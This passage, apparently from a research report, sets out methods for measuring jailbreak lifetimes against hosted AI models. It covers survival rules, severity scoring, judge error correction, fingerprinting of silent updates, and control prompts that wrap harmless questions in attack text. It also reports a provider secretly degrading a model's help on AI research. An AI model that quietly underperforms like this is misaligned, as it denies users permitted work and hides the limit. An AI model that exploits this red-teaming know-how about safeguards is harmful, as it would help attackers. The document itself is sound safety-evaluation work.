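Liu and colleagues found uneven results across GPT-3.5 versions, which suggests that an attack can start working again after an update. A workable rule is to count an attack as revived only if its success rate reaches 20% or more on two successive probes. This is higher than the 10% threshold for death because an attack hovering around a single threshold would keep dying and reviving by chance. If the attack revives within eight weeks of its death, the tester cancels the death and records one life with a gap. After a longer gap, the tester records a second life with its own starting date.

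Eight weeks is an arbitrary choice, meant to separate a fix that the provider briefly withdrew from one that held for a while. The tester should repeat the analysis with four and 12 weeks to see whether the conclusions change. The tester also has to keep probing for eight weeks after the main study ends to confirm the latest deaths.

Suppose an attack works for six weeks, fails for three and then works for another five before failing for good. The rule gives one life of 14 weeks, but the first fix came after six weeks and users were exposed for a total of 11. A report should give all three numbers, since a provider could make any one of them look good if it were reported alone. Multi-state models, which let an attack move back and forth between working and failing, use the whole sequence.

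### Severity and breadth

Jailbreak lifetimes need to be reported separately by severity. Suppose two providers each receive reports of ten severe jailbreaks and 90 minor ones. The first fixes the severe ones in one week and the minor ones in 20 weeks, and the second does the reverse. The median lifetime across all 100 jailbreaks is 20 weeks for the first provider and one week for the second, so the second looks far better even though it left the severe jailbreaks open for 20 weeks.

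In early July 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic published a draft scale that could serve this purpose. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A score of zero here makes the whole jailbreak CJS-0.
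- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

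Because the scores are added, a narrow jailbreak that helps experts a lot can get the same overall level as a broad one that helps them less. Their lifetimes may well differ, because a provider might stop the narrow one by blocking a single task, while the broad one could still work on other tasks. Breadth should therefore have its own column beside the overall level.

The severity level can also change while the attack stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021 the jailbreak is severe, assuming no other tool can find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. Publishing a secret technique raises the level, because the technique becomes easy to obtain. The tester should therefore score severity when the clock starts and keep that score for the analysis. A later fall to CJS-0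 is not a death, because the safeguard still fails.

One reason Anthropic raises a jailbreak's level is that the provider has no quick way to fix it. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but the unadjusted total is safer for a study of lifetimes, because giving higher levels to jailbreaks that are expected to last would make the analysis circular.

Independent assessors would also help. Gleave reports that labs contest the severity of findings, and Anthropic considers the Fable 5 bypass minor, though it led to export controls. The scale is also a draft and covers only cybersecurity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

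### A protocol for one attack

The attack in this invented example is a role-play prompt that a researcher reports to a provider on 4 January 2027.

| Choice | Entry in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Unit | The exact reported string. Eight siblings, written before the first probe, receive the same tests and a separate family lifetime. |
| Requests | Ten on hacking and ten on biology, all of which the model refuses when asked plainly. Each subject has its own lifetime. |
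| Success | A complete, on-topic answer that covers at least 70% of a checklist written in advance. Answers from a fallback model count as failures, but the tester keeps them. |
| Death | A success rate under 10% on two successive weekly probes. The death falls between the last probe at 10% or above and the first of these two. |
| Start | The report on 4 January, which is also the day of the first probe. The tester separately notes the dates of discovery and first posting. |
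| Target | The developer name that always points to the newest version. The clock continues when the provider replaces the model behind it. |
| Interruptions | The clock keeps running if the service goes offline, and the tester reports the offline days separately. |
| Revival | A rate of 20% or more on two successive probes. Within eight weeks it cancels the death, and after that it starts a second life. |
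| Severity | CJS-2 for hacking, with breadth listed separately. Two outside assessors score it on 4 January. For biology, they describe severity in words. |
| End | 5 July 2027, plus eight weeks of probes to confirm late deaths. |

For hacking requests, the string's success rate is 60% on 1 February, 4% on 8 February and 2% on 15 February, so its lifetime is between 28 and 35 days. The rate stays low until 19 April, when it jumps to 45%, and a week later it is 50%. Because this rise comes ten weeks after the first failed probe, the tester keeps the original lifetime and starts a second one. For biology requests, the same string works at every probe through 5 July, so its lifetime there is more than 182 days.

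## Telling a dead attack from random refusals

A short run of refusals can make a working jailbreak look dead. The automated judge that scores the answers also sometimes marks a failure as a success, which can make a dead jailbreak seem to work. How often each mistake occurs depends on the number of tries per probe, the rule for declaring a jailbreak dead and the accuracy of the judge.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

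A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen. An early draw can determine whether the answer opens with an apology or the first step of the instructions, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening.

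In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models and collected ten answers to each prompt. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. Most prompts showed no variation, but these presumably include many jailbreaks that never worked, which a study of lifetimes would leave out. The share of prompts with both extremes is therefore probably higher than one in five among working jailbreaks.

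At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but answers to the same prompt still differ between runs. This is because computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the terms. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one of their examples, the token "know" was more probable than "have" on one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more probable on another (46.65% to 46.64%), and the two answers diverged from there. Hosted models vary, according to the company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025), because a server processes several users' requests in one batch and the batch size changes with the load, which an outside tester cannot control.

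Refusals of plain harmful requests vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 such requests to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, though some of that variation came from the judge. Larsen also found that three answers to a request usually have the same majority verdict as all 20. But the majority verdict doesn't help detect a dead attack, because an attack that works 30% of the time also gets mostly refusals.

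The tester's own setup can change the success rate much more than chance does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the background instructions that set a model's role or tone. Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a personality prompt cut another attack's rate from 54% to 2%, which would count as a death under a 10% threshold even though nobody had patched anything. The tester therefore has to keep the system prompt, temperature, length limit and conversation history the same at every probe. Some variation will remain even then, including any from A/B serving.

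### How often a working attack looks dead

Suppose a tester declares an attack dead when all n tries in a probe fail. If the tries are independent, an attack that still succeeds with probability p fails a whole probe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false death in k probes is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵏ.

The table applies this to an attack with p = 0.3 that never dies and the tester probes weekly for 26 weeks. The last column gives the results if the tester waits for two failed probes in a row.

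| Tries per probe | Answers in 26 weeks | False death, one failed probe | False death, two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | 99% | 47% |
| 10 | 260 | 53% | 2% |
| 20 | 520 | 2% | Under 0.01% |

All five tries in a probe fail 16.8% of the time, so the first false death comes after an average of 1 / 0.168, or about six, probes. A tester who followed a hundred such attacks would report a mean lifetime of about six weeks. The survival curve would fall smoothly, as it would under a constant hazard, with half the attacks apparently dead by the fourth week.

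This error also distorts comparisons between providers. Suppose two providers never patch anything, and the same attack succeeds on 50% of tries against the first and 30% against the second. With five tries a week, the apparent mean lifetimes are 32 weeks and six weeks. The second provider seems to fix jailbreaks five times as fast, although the only difference is how often the attack works.

The formula is also optimistic if the tries are not independent. Ten tries in the same minute may all reach the same version of the model and fail together, so whole probes will fail more often than the table shows.

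### More tries, second probes and early stopping

The simplest way to avoid mistaking random refusals for a dead attack is to make more tries per probe, but the number of answers needed rises in proportion. Adding a confirming probe a week later is usually more efficient. Ten tries with confirmation give about the same protection as 20 without it, using half the answers, and testing on a different day helps if failures cluster in time. The tester must wait a week before announcing a death, although the recorded date is still that of the first failed probe. A patch that lasts less than a week also goes unrecorded.

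If one success is enough to show that an attack is alive, the tester can stop at the first success. With a limit of 20 tries, this gives the same verdicts as making all 20, but a live attack with p = 0.3 needs only 3.3 tries on average. However, the tester no longer gets a good estimate of the success rate, so may miss a fall from 60% to 15%. A single false success from the judge also ends the probe.

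Wald's sequential test, a standard method from the 1940s, uses repeated tries instead of a single answer to judge whether an attack still works. Suppose a live attack succeeds on 30% of tries and a dead one on 5%. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 after each success, and multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, after each failure. The tester records the attack as alive if the score reaches 100 and as dead if it falls to 1/1000.

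With these limits, the chance of declaring a live attack dead is at most 0.1% per probe, or 2.6% over 26 weeks, and the chance of declaring a dead attack live is at most 1% per probe. By my calculation, the test needs about 16 tries on average for the live attack and 35 for the dead one, while a test with a fixed number of tries would need 59 for the same guarantees.

 

The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two values, at around 15%, so it needs an upper limit on tries. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a model's repeated answers to a question have settled on one result. It also finds that the test needs more answers when the alternatives are harder to tell apart.

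Another approach is to stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this, and reports that it cut the planned number of tries by 57% to 97% in nine settings while barely changing the scores. When the rate is near zero, a few failures in a row can make an estimate look precise before a rare success appears. The software therefore treats its margin of error as five times as wide when the estimated rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested it on maths, science, general knowledge and writing, so the savings for jailbreaks may differ. The software also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, which is reasonable within a single probe but not across weeks in which the provider may have changed the model.

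### What a run of failures proves

After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If an attack fails n times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Three hundred failures therefore put the rate below about 1%. Showing that an attack has fallen below a 10% threshold takes 29 failures, since 20 put the rate only below 14% (the approximation gives 15%).

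The count of failures has to start at the probe's first try. If a tester keeps going until 29 failures occur in a row, an attack that succeeds on 10% of tries will produce such a run after about 200 tries on average. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) makes the general point that checking the data partway through a test invalidates the usual error guarantees.

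A tester who wants to check the results after every try can use a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends for model testing. It gives a range for the success rate after each try, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any point. However, this method requires more tries. In one standard version, n straight failures rule out a rate p only when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05 / (n + 1), so ruling out rates of 10% or more takes 69 failures instead of 29.

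### Modelling the success rate

A yes-or-no verdict for each probe discards information. Five failures are weaker evidence that an attack is dead if it had been succeeding on 30% of tries than if it had been succeeding on 90%. A statistical model can account for this by estimating the success rate over time from all the probes.

Take the invented hazard of 0.10 per week, which gives a live attack a 9.5% chance of dying before the next probe. Suppose it succeeded on 30% of tries until now and would never succeed once dead. If the next five tries all fail, the probability that it has died is

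0.095 / (0.095 + 0.905 × 0.7⁵) = 38%.

The attack is still more likely to be alive than dead. Ten failures would raise the probability that it is dead to 79%, and 20 would raise it to 99%. The tester can use these probabilities to estimate the survival curve instead of deciding each week whether the attack is dead.

The drawback is that the result depends on assumptions about the hazard and about how success rates change. A model that allows only sudden deaths will misrepresent an attack that fades gradually. Pilditch's software uses a hierarchical model, which shares information across similar prompts. This would help when each attack gets only a few tries, but it could also hide one string's death if similar strings all still work.

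### When the judge is wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. With a specificity of 95%, a completely dead attack produces at least one false success in 20 tries with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A rule that treats any success as evidence that an attack still works will therefore classify many dead attacks as live. Requiring a confirming probe makes this worse, because the tester then has to wait for two probes in a row with no successes. The next table assumes 20 tries a week, a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%. The live attack again has a true success rate of 30%.

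| Rule for death | Live attack falsely declared dead in 26 weeks | Average delay in dating a real death |
|---|---|---|
| No marked successes, one probe | 2% | 1.8 weeks |
| No marked successes, two probes in a row | Under 0.01% | 8.6 weeks |
| Fewer than three, one probe | 57% | 0.1 weeks |
| Fewer than three, two probes in a row | 2.5% | 0.3 weeks |

The last rule is the only one that keeps both errors small. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from human labels. It found that the judge's mistakes greatly inflate the measured success of attacks that generate many answers and need only one to be marked a success. It recommends collecting several marked successes before treating any of them as real.

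A specificity of 95% is realistic for answers that are hard to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, and the best one marked 5.8% of the failures in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge. Topol's judge marked a success within ten tries for only 7% of the prompts sent to Qwen3. Even if all of those were mistakes, spread evenly over the prompts, the judge would have been wrong on less than 1% of answers. At a specificity of 99%, a dead attack still shows at least one false success in 18% of 20-try probes.

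Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If a judge caught only 6%, an attack that succeeds on 30% of tries would appear to succeed on about 2%, and the tester would immediately declare it dead.

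### Correcting the success rate

If θ is the true success rate, the share of answers that the judge marks as successes is on average

r = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the judge from the table, a marked rate of 23% becomes a true rate of 21%, and a marked rate of 10% becomes 5.9%. A true rate of 10% corresponds to a marked rate of 13.5%, so a tester who applies a 10% threshold to the raw scores is using a stricter definition of death than the protocol's. The formula can give a negative number when the judge marks very few successes, which the tester should report as zero.

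Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this sample. When the true success rate is low, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, so people should spend most of their time labelling answers where the attack failed. In a single probe of 20 tries, chance variation between answers is the main source of error. Over half a year this variation largely averages out, but an error in the estimated specificity shifts every week's result in the same direction.

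*A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* both suggest a simpler correction, which is to multiply the marked success rate by the judge's precision, the share of marked successes that are real. This works poorly in a study of lifetimes because precision falls as an attack dies. For the judge in the table, precision is 96% when an attack succeeds on 60% of tries, 27% when it succeeds on 2%, and zero when it never succeeds. A tester who kept using the precision measured at the start would still count nearly all marked successes as real after the attack had died.

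### Keeping the judge fixed

Judges can disagree even when they follow the same instructions, which is another reason not to switch them during a study. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers. One marked 1,955 as full compliance and the other marked 2,915, which is 49% more.

A hosted model is a risky judge because its provider can update it without notice. An open-weight model is safer because the tester can save the exact weights, instructions and settings. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the judge's randomness. One of Larsen's judges ran at its default temperature and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical answers. For one model, this happened in 3.6% of identical pairs.

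Testers should also save every answer. If a better judge appears or the old one becomes unavailable, they can rescore the whole archive with the new judge and recalculate all the lifetimes. If they used the new judge only on new answers, every record would have a break on the date of the switch.

Even a frozen judge can become less accurate when the tested model changes its style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Fiedler also found a case where using one model's calibration for both models reversed the result of a comparison, with high apparent confidence.

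An update to a single service could have the same effect. Suppose a patch kills an attack, but the model now replies with long, harmless discussions instead of short refusals, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 85%. The judge will then mark 15% of the answers as successes. Correcting for the judge's old error rates gives a success rate of 12%, so the attack seems to have survived. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of answers and estimate the judge's error rates again after any suspected update.

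## Finding out which model answered

When a jailbreak's success rate falls from one week to the next, the tester needs to know whether the provider changed something, and if so, what. The model's name is little help, because a provider can change almost everything about the system while keeping the name. Researchers have developed cheap, sensitive tests that compare a service's answers to ordinary prompts over time. These tests detect changes to the model but can miss changes to the safeguards around it, so a study of jailbreaks also needs control prompts.

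### What can change behind a name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count an undisclosed change to a classifier as a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. At least six things can change while the name stays put:

- **Weights.** DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has moved it through several model versions.
- **System prompt.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, because of rogue employees or a bad update.
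- **Screening classifier.** Anthropic replaced the one on Fable 5 in June 2026.
- **Numerical precision.** A host can store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This is called quantization, and it saves money but slightly alters the answers.
- **Hardware.** A move to different chips can change the rounding, and with it some of the answers.
- **Routing.** A service can send some requests to a different model or server. Anthropic had infrastructure bugs in 2025, including routing errors, that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and took weeks to detect.

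Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one described in the safety documentation, and none discloses in its responses how it routed a request.

### When a different model answers

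Fable 5's fallback, which passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, is a partial exception because the response records the switch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, for developers who use the API, one field names the model that answered and a usage record lists every model that handled the request.

Developers have to request the fallback to Opus 4.8 on every call. Without it, a blocked prompt returns a refusal, so two testers who send the same blocked prompt can record different results. After a block, later turns in the same conversation go straight to Opus 4.8, and only the usage record shows this reliably. A tester who reused the conversation would be timing the jailbreak on the wrong model. A classifier can also interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer, and Opus 4.8 then continues from the unfinished text. Testers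 should therefore start a new conversation for every try and save the usage record with the answer.

The API also helps distinguish a block by a classifier from a refusal by the model itself. Blocks usually have a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. But the category field can be empty, so a missing category doesn't prove that the model itself refused.

The fallback model can change too. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of the original fallback. Such a switch could change how often a jailbreak works on the product as a whole, even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stayed the same.

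Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic initially made Fable 5 less effective at helping develop frontier language models, without telling users. A tester would have seen a worse answer with no sign of the cause. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this hidden restriction with a visible fallback. Outsiders who want to detect such changes need tests that don't depend on the provider's disclosures.

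### Comparing two samples of text

The most general approach is to collect answers to the same prompts on two dates and test whether they could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a simple measure of similarity, the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. They then calculate

D = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

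If nothing has changed, D is close to zero. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates D each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that something has changed.

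With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting reduced precision or a watermark in the text. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published. Eleven differed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights, but its answers can be compared with an earlier sample from the same service.

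*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares simpler features, such as the number of words in each answer. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old answers and 55% of the new ones have under 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points. Using word counts alone, the test detected a 3-point shift in the mixture of two OpenAI models 97% of the time, but each sample contained 11,000 texts, far too many for a weekly check of one jailbreak. Larger changes need fewer texts, and 3,000 invented book reviews were enough to detect an extra instruction in the system prompt.

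The rank-based uniformity test needs only about 100 answers from the service, but the tester must also have a copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proceed as follows:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once, and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the local copy.
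3. Find where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.
4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly from lowest to highest.

If the service runs the same model, about a tenth of its answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues reliably detected hidden system prompts that jailbreak the model, but mostly failed to detect 8-bit precision. The method works for checking companies that host open-weight models, but not for Claude or GPT, because outsiders don't have the weights.

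### Token probabilities and undecided inputs

Testers who see only a model's text know which token it chose but not how likely the other tokens were. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary a little between requests, so the researchers average each token's value over about ten requests and compare the averages from two periods. They test the difference by shuffling labels, as Gao and colleagues do.

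This method can detect a single step of further training. Sampling once an hour for a year costs about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services the study reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. The study followed 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but wouldn't give details.

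B3IT, from the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, gets similar sensitivity from text alone by using prompts for which the model's top next tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose two tokens are tied for most likely, and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share of the two tokens' total probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the scores are in effect multiplied by 1,000, and the share rises to 99.995%.

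To find such prompts, the tester sends many random short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose answers don't all start with the same token. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 in all. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

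Chauvin and colleagues found undecided prompts on 78% of 131 commercial services. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected a model's name to an entirely different model. But they excluded services costing more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the results are weak evidence about the expensive frontier models that jailbreak researchers care about most. Two services also hid the model's reasoning, including its first token.

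| Method | Access needed | New answers per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Word counts and similar features | Text | Thousands | Not given | Detects a 3-point shift in a mixture |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy | 100 | Not given | Good for hidden jailbreak prompts, poor for 8-bit precision |
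| Token probabilities | Probabilities | 10 | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15 | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The decimals under "Accuracy" are the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They come from two versions of a benchmark made up mostly of small changes. The benchmark and the last two methods come from the same researchers. Model equality testing does much better on larger changes. In simulations, it detected nearly every case where one model was replaced with another from a different family.

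Frequent testing also creates false alarms. A test with a 5% error rate, repeated weekly for half a year, has a 74% chance of raising at least one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by accumulating evidence from one check to the next, much as Wald's test does from one try to the next. Each fingerprint, a set of answers that characterises a model, takes 800 very short requests. In controlled trials, the first fingerprint after a change was enough to detect it, except when the temperature fell from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect.

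### What a fingerprint misses

A fingerprint describes how the model answers ordinary prompts, which a separate classifier normally lets through. If a provider installs a stricter classifier for requests about hacking, the model's reply to the letter "x" will stay the same. Anthropic's June patch to Fable 5 was a change of this type. Anthropic also says it has kept revising its safeguards since the model's launch, and an outsider watching only a fingerprint could miss all of those revisions.

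Fingerprints can also shift when nothing relevant to safety has changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alert about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that the character-matching test flagged one service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. Once they restored the space, the test flagged it only 21% of the time.

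A change in the fingerprint doesn't prove that the provider patched a jailbreak, and safeguards may change while the fingerprint stays the same. If an attack stops working but the fingerprint hasn't changed, a separate safeguard is the more likely cause. If the attack stops working and the fingerprint changes within the same hour, the model itself has probably changed, although the timing could be a coincidence. Estimating how updates affect the hazard also requires the dates of detected changes.

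### Control prompts

To detect changes in the safeguards, the tester needs prompts that might trigger them. The most useful control is the attack wrapper around a harmless question. For a role-play jailbreak, the tester keeps the whole role-play text and replaces the forbidden request with a question about baking bread, for instance. If the model used to answer this and now refuses, the provider has probably blocked the wrapper's wording. For example, Shen and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 that would not add 1 and 1 when the question was inside a known jailbreak.

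At every probe, the tester should send the plain harmful requests again, along with the harmless question on its own and some legitimate requests close to the forbidden subject, such as routine debugging if the jailbreak is about hacking. These legitimate requests are useful because stricter classifiers tend to block some of them by mistake. Anthropic said that Fable 5's new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

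When an attack fails, the controls narrow down the cause:

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The harmless question fails even without the wrapper | An outage, a ban or a usage limit |
| The harmless question works alone but gets a refusal inside the wrapper | A block on the wrapper's wording |
| The model answers the wrapped question but ignores the role-play | The model follows the wrapper's instructions less well |
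| Legitimate requests near the subject get more refusals | A stricter safeguard for the whole subject |
| All the controls give the same results as before | A safeguard that reacts to the harmful request inside the wrapper, or to the harmful answer |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because a good general defence and a filter for the exact combination of wrapper and request would both produce this result. Distinguishing them requires testing siblings that the provider hasn't seen.

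The tester must keep the control prompts the same throughout the study and should send them alongside the attack attempts, with the same settings. It also helps to send the harmless control prompts from a second account that never sends attacks. If the wrapped harmless question fails only on the attacking account, the provider has probably restricted that account rather than patched the jailbreak.

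### Weaker everywhere or patched for half

A/B serving can produce the same average success rate as a change that affects everyone. If a jailbreak's success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every try may now succeed with probability 0.4. Alternatively, half the accounts may have a patched version on which the jailbreak never works, while for the other half it still succeeds with probability 0.8.

The tester can separate these explanations by making ten tries on each of several authorised test accounts. Both predict an average of four successes per account, but they predict different spreads. If every try has the same chance, the number of successes has a variance of

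10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4,

and a standard deviation of 1.5. If half the accounts have the patch, the variance has two parts. The random variation within accounts contributes an average of 0.8 (1.6 for unpatched accounts and zero for patched ones). The difference between accounts contributes 16, because every account's expected count, 0 or 8, is four away from the average. The total is 16.8, for a standard deviation of 4.1.

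Ten accounts might have 4, 2, 5, 3, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2 and 5 successes in the first case, and 0, 8, 0, 9, 7, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8 in the second. A standard test adds up the squared distances from the average and divides the sum by 2.4. If every try has the same chance of success, the result is usually around 9 and exceeds 17 only about 5% of the time. The result is 9 in the first case and 68 in the second.

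A wide spread across accounts could mean that the provider assigns versions by account, conversation, region or server. The tester should therefore repeat the tries on another day in new conversations. If the tries fail on the same accounts again, and the harmless controls still work on them, assignment by account is more likely. Adding accounts helps more than making more tries on each one. If only a tenth of accounts have the patch, a test with ten accounts will miss it 35% of the time, however many tries the tester makes.

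The tester needs the provider's permission to use these accounts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or forbade competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing. But a provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could give them all the same version, even unintentionally. The tester should therefore ask the provider to assign versions to them as it does to ordinary accounts.

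### When the version changes with each request

If the provider picks a version at random for each request, accounts no longer differ in their chance of success. Each try has a 50% chance of reaching the unpatched version, where it succeeds 80% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The number of successes per account then has the same distribution as if a single version answered every request and the jailbreak worked 40% of the time. Successes and failures alone can't distinguish these two cases, however many tries are made.

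The tester then needs other evidence about each response, such as a field that names the model. Without such evidence, methods for catching companies that secretly send part of their traffic to a cheaper model may help. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for partial replacement in the form of a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model, whereas an ordinary change of settings shifts all the answers a little. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests sent to the substitute, but it needs the substitute's fingerprint beforehand.

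These methods can miss a substitute model that handles only a small share of requests. *KBF* (2026) tested four pairs of comparable models, such as Claude Opus and Kimi-K2, and found that the substitute had to handle between 22% and 55% of requests before two rounds of questions would detect it 95% of the time. A patched version of the same model would presumably be harder to detect, because its ordinary answers would be more similar to the original's. If the versions differ only in their classifiers, their ordinary answers may not differ at all.

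### Recording a partial rollout

Providers may release a patch to some accounts first and extend it to others later. Averaging success rates over all accounts can then date the jailbreak's death too early. In this hypothetical rollout, the jailbreak succeeds on 80% of tries without the patch and never with it. Each stage starts in the week shown.

| Week | Accounts with the patch | Average success rate | Success rate on unpatched accounts |
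|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | None left |

In week 5, the jailbreak still worked as well as ever for one account in ten, even though the average success rate had fallen below the 10% threshold between weeks 2 and 4. Instead of only an average, the tester should record the estimated share of patched accounts at each probe and the success rates among patched and unpatched accounts. The jailbreak dies when its success rate falls below the threshold in both groups, which here happens between weeks 4 and 6. The record also shows that the patch first appeared by week 2 and that the average account was exposed for 3.2 weeks.

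The shares will be imprecise. If 18 of 20 test accounts have the patch, the true share could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Even if all 20 have it, a small unpatched group may remain. If 5% of all accounts are unpatched, a sample of 20 will include none of them about 36% of the time. The death record should therefore state how many accounts the tester used.

If the provider withdraws the patch after week 2, the share of patched accounts returns to zero. The tester records neither a death nor a revival, because the jailbreak never stopped working on the other accounts.

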